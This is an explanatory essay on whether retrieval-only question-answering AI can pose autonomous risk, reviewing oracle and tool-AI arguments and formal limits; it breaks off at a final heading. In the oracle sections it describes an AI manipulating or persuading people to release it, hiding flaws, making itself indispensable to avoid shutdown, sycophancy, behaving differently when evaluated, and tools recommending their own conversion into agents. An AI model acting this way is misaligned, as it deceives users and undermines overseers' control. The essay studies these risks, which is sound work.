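# Can AI systems that only retrieve stored information pose autonomous risks?

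## Retrieval-only systems and autonomous risk defined

Question answering is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. Many of these programs search a fixed collection of documents or a database and return what they find, either word for word or restated. Companies use them for customer service and technical support, and medical researchers have begun testing them on clinical guidelines.

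Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that might improve themselves or act in the world without anyone directing them. A system that only looks things up can do neither if its stored collection and its model never change, nothing carries over from one question to the next, and its answers go only to a person who reads them. Few current products meet all of these conditions, and the model inside one that does may be capable of far more than looking things up.

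### How question answering by retrieval works

Programs that answer questions from stored information date back to at least 1961, when BASEBALL answered questions about one year of Major League games. LUNAR answered questions about rocks from the Apollo missions, and in 1971 it handled 90% of the questions in its field from untrained people. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

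When the system receives a question, a component called the retriever searches the knowledge store (the documents, database or table that the answers come from) and ranks the items it finds by how well they match the question. The system then builds an answer from the top-ranked items.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind over a single document, the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer. They split the guideline into overlapping chunks of about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, one search compares embeddings and another compares words. The program merges the two rankings, a second model rescores the best 20 chunks, and the top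 five go to a language model along with the question. The top five chunks had a recall of 92% when measured against the reference passages for each question.

For autonomous risk, the last step matters most. An extractive system copies out a stretch of stored text. It may pick the wrong passage, but every word of the answer comes from the store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model called the generator takes the retrieved passages and writes an answer of its own. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the design and expressed one version of it as a probability:

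$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

*x* is the question, *z* a retrieved passage and *y* the answer, which the generator produces one token at a time. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The second is the probability of each next token, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The formula adds up the results over the *k* best passages (five or ten during training). The symbols η and θ stand for the parameters of the retriever and the generator, which are numbers that change during training and stay constant when someone uses the model. The passage is only one of the generator's inputs, and what the generator learned in training can also affect the answer through θ, even if the store doesn't contain it.

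On a standard set of test questions, the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it, where an extractive system would have scored zero. That early system's answers still depended mostly on the stored text. The researchers asked it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the copy from the matching year and at most 12% with the other.

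That generator had 400 million parameters. The open-weight models that Vollmer and colleagues tested had between 24 billion and 685 billion, and models of that size depend less on the store. Access to the guideline raised the accuracy of the smallest, Mistral Small, by 0.94 points on a five-point scale, as scored by another language model. The gains for the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.36 points), and for OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.30 points) were not statistically significant. The strongest models already had much of the medical knowledge in their parameters, though part of the pattern may come from scores bunching near the top of the scale. Retrieval still reduced fabrication in every model, and the share of answers with invented or false claims fell from 42% to 4% overall.

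### The four conditions

A product built on such a model is therefore "retrieval-only" because of how people have set it up, whatever the model could do elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, makes the same separation in its glossary. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The four conditions apply to the system:

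1. The store is fixed. The system works from a frozen copy and cannot add to it, alter it or fetch anything newer.
2. The parameters are fixed. No training takes place while the system is in use.
3. Nothing carries over between questions. Every question meets the system in the same starting state.
4. The only output is an answer shown to a person. No other software acts on the answer, and the system cannot send messages, run code or operate other programs.

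The first three conditions rule out self-improvement. A system can improve through its own work only if some trace of that work remains where the system can use it later, whether in the documents, the parameters or a separate memory. If none of those can change, the system is the same after ten thousand questions as it was before the first. The fourth condition rules out direct action, since the system's only output is text on a screen. The generator may still reason at length or search the store several times while answering a question, but none of that work is kept afterward.

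All this follows from the definitions alone. Applying it to a particular product requires checking how the product works, because the label "RAG" is a poor guide. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes web search results as a source for RAG, alongside internal company databases. Searching the web is live retrieval, which breaks the first condition even if the system has read-only access, meaning permission to fetch information but not to change anything. General-purpose assistants also come with extra features. When Vollmer and colleagues set up a commercial assistant based on GPT-5 to answer from the guideline, they had to turn off web browsing, image generation and a tool for running code.

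Parameters can also change. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that trains retrieved knowledge into an add-on memory made of parameters. The teacher is a language model given the retrieved evidence, and the add-on is trained to shift the same model's predictions towards the teacher's when the evidence is absent. The aim is to reduce the need for searching, and the developers run the training, so this is not yet a system improving itself. But the method does turn lookups into lasting changes, which violates the second condition.

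Putting the conditions on the system is practical because an administrator can check whether it has a web connection, while nobody can measure a model's full abilities with confidence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers focus on where people deploy an AI, what it can access and what they permit it to do, because its capabilities and inclinations are too uncertain to base interventions on today. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. Capability thresholds, the stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, are instead based on the model.

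### A hospital assistant, checked against the conditions

A hospital might give its doctors an assistant with 2,000 guideline documents, all copied on the same day and never updated. When a doctor asked about follow-up after surgery, the assistant would retrieve a few passages, write a paragraph with citations and display it. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* describes a real prototype that uses similar material from StatPearls, a medical reference database. Its developers downloaded an archive of 9,559 files on March 2, 2025 and indexed the cleaned text for search.

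The hospital's store meets the first condition, so its answers can go out of date. If a committee revises a recommended dose in April, the assistant keeps giving the old one until staff load a new edition. Loading it may change many answers at once, as the Wikipedia swap did, but people make that change. If the assistant fetched the latest version from the publisher's website whenever a doctor asked, the system would not meet the condition.

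Whether the parameters stay fixed depends partly on who runs the model. A hospital can keep one exact version of an open-weight model on its own machines for years, but if it rents a model over the internet, it relies on the supplier not to change it. Vollmer and colleagues list version changes among the limits on reproducing their own results with hosted models. After a supplier's update, the hospital is running a different system from the one it checked, even though the update is not self-improvement.

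Features added for convenience can give the assistant memory. The hospital will probably keep a log of questions and answers for audits, which is harmless as long as the assistant cannot access it. A chat history that allows follow-up questions relaxes the third condition for the length of a conversation. If the assistant could save its own best answers among the guidelines, it would have a writable memory, meaning a store that it can add to and that its later answers depend on. It would then fail both the first and third conditions.

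The fourth condition holds while a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do, but not once the assistant can place an order that the pharmacy's software processes before anyone has looked at it. Some hospital systems already have closer ties to other software. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* describes a RAG system that searches guidelines and clinical protocols, along with an agent that connects to the hospital's information system. The agent extracts patient data, standardizes it and merges it into a form the RAG component can use. The description doesn't suggest that the agent prescribes anything, but the system is not retrieval-only, because the agent's output goes to other software and its material changes with the patients.

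### Self-improvement, autonomous action and autonomous risk

Researchers disagree about what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses a model's control over its own processes and tools. The survey sorts ways of measuring agents under five headings rather than using a yes-or-no test: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and coherence over time. Here, an agent means a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next.

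Self-improvement is a lasting rise in a system's ability that the system itself brings about. This is narrower than what Lassiter and Bent call learning and adaptation, which covers any ability to improve performance and modify behavior. A better answer after longer reasoning doesn't count as self-improvement because the gain doesn't last. A new edition of the guidelines brings a lasting gain, but it doesn't count because the hospital's staff brought it about. A system that rewrites its own store every night doesn't count either if it gets no better at its job.

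Autonomous action means that a system changes something outside itself without a person approving or carrying out that step. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent software, uses a similar idea to separate agents from RAG systems, which it describes as lacking both planning and action. The claim about action is safer than the claim about planning, because a system with a strong generator could meet all four conditions and still write an excellent plan as its answer, although it could not carry the plan out.

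Autonomous risk is the risk of serious harm from what an AI system does without a person directing each step. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things that loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A retrieval-only design limits the opportunity but does not change the model's capabilities or propensities.

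How much protection that gives depends on which abilities matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They judged the case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and their evidence only covers systems up to mid-2025. One of the eight properties is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other machines. A system that can only display text cannot do that. But the list also includes persuasion and strategic deception, which require only text and a reader. A capable enough model might get a person to act on its behalf. Much of the argument about "oracle AI", a hypothetical, very capable AI confined to answering questions, concerns this possibility,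 which is also the one serious gap in the fourth condition.

### Wrong answers and misuse

Suppose a hospital patient receives a dangerous overdose. If the assistant misstated the dose and a doctor trusted it, the cause was an error. If someone asked the assistant how much of the drug would kill and then gave that amount, it was misuse. It would be autonomous action only if the assistant ordered the drug itself and nobody reviewed the order, which the fourth condition makes impossible.

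Errors are the everyday danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Retrieval reduces errors, but 4% of answers in the oral cancer study still contained false or invented claims, which would be a lot of answers in a busy hospital. Errors become a larger problem when people stop checking for them. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise them effectively. A retrieval-only assistant could gradually lead to the passive kind if doctors approved whatever it showed them. This falls narrowly outside autonomous risk as defined here, because a person would still be taking every step.

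Misuse raises a harder challenge to the focus on autonomy. On one influential account, catastrophic AI risk requires a system that combines advanced capability with planning and an understanding of power. Critics reply that capability is enough, because people can supply the rest. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and its makers did the planning. On this view, a powerful AI without agency could do catastrophic damage if a state or a determined group used it, perhaps sooner than an autonomous system could, because less has to be built first.

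The same could be said of every dangerous technology, but advanced AI would be useful in far more fields than any single weapon, and copying it costs almost nothing. A person and an AI working together may simply form an agent, which the original account already covers. Where the planning happens still matters in practice, because preventing misuse means controlling who has access and watching what they do, while preventing autonomous harm means limiting what the system can do without being asked.

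The critics are right that a retrieval-only system can give dangerous answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the hospital used such a model without those safeguards to search its 2,000 guidelines, the knowledge would still be in the model's parameters. All four conditions can hold while the assistant gives a dangerous answer to someone who asks for one.

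## Arguments about AI that only answers questions

Long before anyone built a RAG system, people were arguing about whether an AI that only answered questions would be safe. Much of that debate dates from 2011 and 2012 and concerns hypothetical systems more intelligent than any human. Some are oracles, and others are tool AIs, which compute and display options but leave people to carry them out. Neither has to be retrieval-only, because an oracle might keep learning from its users and a tool AI might search through millions of plans that nobody has written down. An objection to either may therefore not apply to a hospital assistant that meets the four conditions.

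### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He made it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design advanced AI with goals good for humanity. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky also discusses Watson, which acted on its best answer when it played *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could just as easily have had it list its top candidates with their scores.

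Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that run the same kind of calculation but differ in the step that follows. The calculation finds the action that would maximize some parameter, given a data set. An agent then executes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. Programmers can choose the tool version as long as they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. Such a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but its instructions would give it no reason to deceive anyone.

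Karnofsky's idea grew out of a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky describes a two-line program that predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could have side effects. For example, a powerful system might take over vast amounts of hardware to work out an answer or test it.

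In 2012, Karnofsky answered worries about data collection by treating the data set D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what it would collect and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. He allowed that a tool might have a few safe, pre-approved ways to fetch data, such as Google's programming interface, and might gain more freedom as people found reviews they could safely skip.

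That exception is live retrieval, so a tool AI in Karnofsky's sense need not be retrieval-only. He also thought people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a better tool, so its parameters could change. His tool also compares courses of action. A retriever doesn't do this, so any planning in a RAG system happens in the generator.

### Choosing what to tell the user

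Karnofsky complained that the institute had hardly addressed the idea of tool AI. The closest discussion he could find was an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky had argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how it acquires knowledge and pick a good answer from a huge space of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software already does a lot of optimizing without becoming an agent.

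The institute's defenders then objected in more detail that calling the program a "tool" left out the hard parts of its design. Karnofsky's program would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, search for plans and explain the result, but he had not specified how it would do any of this. It also could not check every possible plan. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where any one solution is easy to test, it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and another 15 to prove that 20 are always enough. A planner working on real problems would have to settle for plans that were good enough, and which ones it found would depend on the shortcuts in its search.

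Explaining the plan is harder still. If someone asks the chess program Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A useful tool must therefore have some criterion for selecting what to tell the user. Suppose the criterion is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs about the future. If a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the tool could predict certain death, and the patient could despair and commit suicide. The prediction would then be accurate, and the death would also satisfy the request, since it ends the disease at no expense. If the tool instead selects explanations by how good the outcome is, it may choose a useful lie over the truth. Under either criterion, the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

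The best reply is that Karnofsky's program prints what it calculated, without comparing possible reports by what the reader would do after seeing them. Programmers can leave this comparison out, but people may then struggle to understand the reports when the problem is hard.

The objection does not apply to an extractive system, because it selects stored text that matches the question and displays it. A RAG system is harder to judge. The formula of Lewis and colleagues has no term for what the reader will do next, but the parameters come from training, and developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards a model for its effect on the people rating it. They give sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a current example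 of the harm.

So a weaker version of the objection does apply to the hospital assistant. If a doctor's question hints at a preferred treatment, the generator may slant its summary of an accurate guideline. Fixing the parameters at installation doesn't remove any such tendency they already encode. But the doctor can check the answer much more easily than Deep Blue's user could, because the answer cites the relevant passage, which is only a page long.

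### Influence through answers

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that even an oracle AI, which only answers questions, would be difficult to control. If the AI were perfectly isolated physically, its answers would still give it one way out, because the people who read them could also let it out.

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes how a superintelligent oracle could exploit this. It could promise an end to poverty or disease, find the argument most likely to sway a particular person, or supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. As evidence that talk alone can be enough, the paper cites a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and other people played its gatekeepers. The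 gatekeepers earned $10 if they refused to release him, and three out of five let him out. We can't infer from five games with a $10 stake how often real operators would give in, but the games do show that a gatekeeper's determination is unreliable.

For this to happen with a real system, the AI would have to be persuasive, and its answers would have to push consistently towards some end. A long campaign would also need some continuity, and a retrieval-only design removes much of it. The assistant can't learn over several weeks which arguments work on a particular doctor, and it can't leave itself notes in the store. The companion paper similarly recommends resetting an oracle after every run to prevent some long-term plans from emerging.

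Resetting the generator between conversations doesn't remove a tendency built into its parameters. If it slightly favors answers that encourage people to rely on it, it will do so in ten thousand separate conversations without remembering any of them. Users can also supply the missing memory, as when a doctor pastes yesterday's answer into today's question.

Answers can change the world even if the system isn't pursuing a goal. The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow Google Maps and Waze that the advice changes the traffic, and because the programs optimize each driver's route separately, they may make driving in an area worse for everyone. A hospital assistant that every doctor consulted could similarly change prescribing across the hospital. Its parameters and stored information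 are fixed, so those changes would not affect its later answers, whereas they could in a system that developers train on users' reactions.

The companion paper still considers oracles strictly safer than AIs that can act freely. It argues that a safe oracle is also easier to specify. Groups that disagree about almost everything else could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas each of them would want an autonomous AI to follow its own values. The paper suggests several extra precautions:

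- Limit the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at persuasion.
- Put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if they all hit on the same one.
- Check a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't tell which ones people will test.

Random checks work only on questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. This is a serious limitation for a superintelligence, whose most valuable answers would be the ones nobody could check. It matters much less for a retrieval assistant because the correct answer should be in the store. If a hospital checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers against the guidelines and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.3%, provided later questions resembled the earlier ones. But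 such a check could easily miss a bias that appeared only in rare, important cases.

The objection that an AI could manipulate people through its answers remains the strongest under all four conditions, and it applies to any RAG system whose generator is persuasive enough. A persuasive generator may not be inclined to manipulate anyone, and much of the later work on oracles tries to ensure that it isn't.

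### An oracle with no concept of itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a question-answering AI, or oracle, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). It would learn to predict missing pieces of data, perhaps from the whole internet, and build a model of the world. The model might include the fact that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but nothing in it would identify that project as "me". Byrnes argued that a system unaware that it exists can't try to preserve itself or plan how its answers will affect people.

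Users would ask such an oracle for predictions rather than advice. To find a cure for cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The oracle might describe scientists combining two existing therapies, and the users could then try that combination.

Byrnes also considered what would happen if the oracle had read-only access to the internet after its cancer cure became famous. It would read about an AI oracle in Mexico and start predicting what that oracle would do. If it wrongly predicted that that oracle gave manipulative answers, its own answers might become manipulative. He considered this very unlikely but suggested asking only about scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles. A retrieval-only system is better protected against this because its store contains no news about the effects of its own answers,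 at least until someone loads a newer edition.

The main objection, from a commenter under the post, is that nobody knows how to build an oracle like this. Awareness of its own effects on the world would help a system predict the world, so training it to predict well could be enough to make it self-aware. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be one. Byrnes called his proposal preliminary brainstorming and withdrew one of his three examples. Another commenter pointed out that evolution is not self-aware, yet its results look a lot like self-preservation and acquiring resources.

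Byrnes's defense doesn't cover a RAG system built on a current language model. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, which is hard to explain if they represent nothing about their own situation. Leaving documents about the assistant out of the document store would be easy, but it wouldn't remove what the language model learned about AI systems in training.

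One of Byrnes's ideas does apply to retrieval systems. He suggested that an oracle could help improve itself if people described it in the third person and asked how scientists might improve that type of system. Hospital staff could ask their assistant how to improve its retriever, and a strong generator might give good advice. This isn't self-improvement as defined here, because the staff would have to make the changes, but the distinction would weaken if they installed every suggestion without understanding it.

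### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most developed current case for non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. On their account, an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design aims to eliminate goals and, as a second safeguard, minimizes affordances.

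The system has two components: a world model, which generates theories about the causes of what it observes, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms, propose an infection as the cause and get back a probability of 0.8. The system can output only its best estimate, so in principle it cannot choose an answer based on how it would affect the doctor. It also keeps no memory between queries, which the researchers consider important because an agent needs some lasting state to pursue a goal.

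A frozen set of parameters is a lasting state too, however, and a goal could sit there. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses this by restricting how developers train the part that makes the predictions, which they call the Predictor. It sets two main requirements:

- The training data must separate facts from claims. If an article claims that a drug works, the data records that its author wrote this. Whether the drug really works is a separate, hidden fact that the Predictor has to infer. The aim is to have it explain what people write instead of imitating them and picking up their drives.
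- Training must be "consequence-invariant". Developers train on a fixed data set and never reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers brought about in the world. It can still predict the consequences of an answer, but nothing in training favors one consequence over another.

Given some assumptions, the researchers prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

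$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

*Q* is a Predictor, and νₜ gives the probability of ending up with each possible Predictor after *t* steps of training. The researchers group Predictors into bands by how far their training scores fall short of the ideal. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training has favored any of them, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

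These numbers are only an illustration, and the strength of the result depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that the harms in question would require a Predictor to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way, and very few possible Predictors would do so by chance. The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training never rewards that pattern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a process hidden in the parameters might still steer the answers while giving plausible explanations for them. They argue that it would have to reveal itself in its explanations or produce the same rare pattern of errors.

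A retrieval-only system also keeps no memory between questions, but the language model that usually writes its answers fails both training requirements. Developers train it to continue text people wrote, then reward it for answers people like. Bengio and colleagues identify these two practices as likely sources of hidden goals. If they are right, the four conditions can stop a model from acting directly on a hidden goal but can't make its answers honest.

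A hospital could have both kinds of protection if it put a Scientist AI behind the four conditions, but it can't yet do so because the 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims without giving a finished method. A Scientist AI also wouldn't always be retrieval-only. One of its main intended uses is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail's output goes straight to other software, which breaks the rule that only a person receives the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, and it recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

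### Reasons to lift the restrictions

Others accept that a system might be safe while it only answers questions, but predict that people will turn it into something else. In his emails to Karnofsky, Tallinn imagined an oracle that could improve itself but didn't. He thought such a system would be inherently unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen.

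Karnofsky agreed that this oracle would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. He said Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two, and he thought connecting them was neither easy nor tempting. His critics replied in 2012 that AI developers already found self-driving cars more interesting than route advice. They also pointed out that most software acts without the user's approval. A car's stability control, for instance, brakes without waiting for the driver to agree.

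Bengio and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper that someone could convert a Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. This loop would also work on a RAG system with a strong generator, and might need only a few lines of code. It would break the rule about output, because software would be acting on the answers, and would supply the memory that the system lacks. With an extractive system, the loop would produce little except more passages from the guidelines. How easily someone can turn a retrieval-only product into an agent therefore depends mostly on the generator.

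Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend turning itself into an agent. Its owners might ask for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. A less obvious plan could have this result as a side effect, or could arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

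Some commenters thought this proved too little. One said that a tool is passive by default, and that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. He admitted that his argument clearly held only in a toy example, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems was a much longer project.

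His argument assumes a system that searches widely for plans and can include itself in them. A question about follow-up after surgery doesn't require such a search, and a retriever can't perform one. But if a hospital manager asked an assistant with a strong generator how to cut waiting times, it might well recommend connecting the assistant to the appointment system. That could be good advice, and the hospital would still have to decide whether to follow it.

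Branwen thinks that hospitals and everyone else will usually choose agents, because people want results more than advice. Someone who looks up directions, for example, wants to arrive and would rather not drive at all. Keeping a person involved also limits a process's speed. If people take up a share *s* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*s* times as fast. In Branwen's example, human oversight accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can never become more than twice as fast. For a doctor who spends two minutes reading an answer that took five seconds to produce, *s* is 0.96, so even an instant answer would save only 4% of the time, and the hospital would have to remove the doctor to save much more.

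People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. Branwen writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay the switch to agents, and he cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for the opposing view that narrow tools will win economically. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to get ahead in a race for power, and he argued that this called for security measures to stop them. The economic argument gives no reason to think that a retrieval-only assistant would act while its restrictions are in place.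 It does suggest that a hospital will face growing pressure to let the assistant place orders, and that someone will need to defend the restrictions.

Branwen also claims that agents are more intelligent than tools. The short argument is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. It should therefore match any tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. The longer argument lists ways that choosing actions improves learning. For example, a program that selects its own training examples may need far fewer of them. In one simplified problem, the number needed for an error rate of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

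A retrieval-only system can have some of these advantages. Branwen's notion of actions includes deciding which parts of the input to focus on, how long to compute and what to look up. A generator can do all of this while answering a single question. The developers could also have trained the generator as an agent before freezing its parameters. The hospital would then own a product that can't act but contains a model that learned by acting. This weakens the claim that such products must be less intelligent.

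A system that meets the four conditions can't keep learning from its actions once it is in use. Branwen presents this as a weakness of tools, writing that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" because it can only make its best guess from the data it already has. For anyone worried about self-improvement, this limit is the main advantage of a fixed store.

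## Formal limits of a system with a fixed store

A few lines of algebra prove Branwen's informal remark that a tool can't lift itself by its bootstraps, at least for a retrieval-only system. One step of the proof fails once the system has a memory. Other formal results are less reassuring because they show how much a system can do without learning anything, provided something carries out its answers and queries it again.

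### Why performance cannot rise

A retrieval-only system is a function:

$$a = f(q, R(q, D))$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* the knowledge store, *R* the retriever and *a* the answer. The function *f* is the generator, including its fixed parameters. Most generators produce text partly at random, so *f* has one more input, ε, which is a new random value for each question.

Suppose a hospital marks answers from 0 to 1 with a fixed marking scheme *s*. The expected mark on a question is then

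$$v(q) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\,s(q,\, f(q, R(q, D), \varepsilon))\,\big]$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how many questions the system has already answered, or on what they were, because the generator, the retriever and the store are constant and each random draw is independent of earlier ones. So *v(q)* is the same on the first day as after ten thousand questions, and so is its average over any fixed set of test questions. The proof still holds if the system searches the store five times or reasons for an hour before answering, because *f* includes those steps.

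Measured scores will still vary by chance. On 200 test questions with an expected score of 90%, the standard deviation could be as much as two percentage points. A rise from 88% to 92% between two runs would not be good evidence that the system had learned something.

The proof assumes that the test questions stay fixed, but real users change theirs. Doctors who learn to phrase their questions well will get better answers from the same system. The proof also assumes a fixed marking scheme, so it doesn't cover answers that go out of date. It also requires the system's random numbers to be unrelated to earlier questions. Computers usually produce random numbers with a small program whose internal state carries over from one question to the next, but this doesn't violate the requirement as long as the state is unrelated to what people asked.

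### When the store can change

Now let the system write to its store. After question *t*, it updates the store by some rule *U*, which may use the question, the answer and any feedback *r*:

$$D_{t+1} = U(D_t, q_t, a_t, r_t)$$

The expected mark becomes

$$v_t(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(q,\, f(q, R(q, D_t), \varepsilon))\,\big]$$

and it now depends on *t*, because *D* does. The proof breaks at this one step, although the parameters are exactly what they were before.

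The assistant can now improve, but nothing guarantees that it will. Suppose doctors ask 100 different questions equally often, and the assistant always gets 90 of them right and, until corrected, the other 10 wrong. Whenever it gets one wrong, the doctor corrects it and the assistant saves the correction. Each of the 10 has a 1% chance of being the next question, so the expected number still wrong after *t* questions is 10 × 0.99ᵗ. Expected accuracy rises from 90% to about 96% after 100 questions and 99.5% after 300. If the assistant saved its own answers without corrections, it would keep making the same 10 mistakes, and it might get worse by retrieving a saved mistake as evidence for a related question.

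*Memento-Skills* (2026) formally describes agents of this kind. The language model is frozen, and each decision depends on the current situation and a past case retrieved from a memory that grows with use. Several experiments, including *Memento* (2025), have measured gains from such a memory.

In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out conditions under which an agent with frozen parameters and a growing memory is sure to do well in the long run. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. Their measure is regret, the gap between the agent's total loss and that of the best procedure in a comparison class. Each procedure in the class is judged on the consequences its own actions would have had, including any different feedback. If regret grows more slowly than the number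 of tasks, the average excess loss per task shrinks towards zero.

One part of their bound covers the cost of learning which saved policy to use:

$$\frac{C}{\eta} + \frac{\eta V}{2}$$

*C* measures the complexity of the sequence of policies the agent has to match, *V* measures the uncertainty in the feedback, and η is how fast the agent shifts towards policies that have done well. With the best choice of η, the total cost is √(2*CV*). If *C* were 5 and *V* equaled the number of tasks, the cost per task would be at most 0.1 over 1,000 tasks and 0.01 over 100,000.

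The rest of the bound must also shrink, which requires the agent to find useful policies often enough and carry them out reliably within its budget. If each change of policy causes a settling-in loss and no policy can run for more than a fixed number of tasks, the average loss per task from these changes never shrinks to zero. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these conditions, but testing whether a particular agent meets them requires experiments. The guarantee is also only that the agent catches up with the best procedure in the class, which is much weaker than improvement without limit.

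### What an answer can reveal about the world

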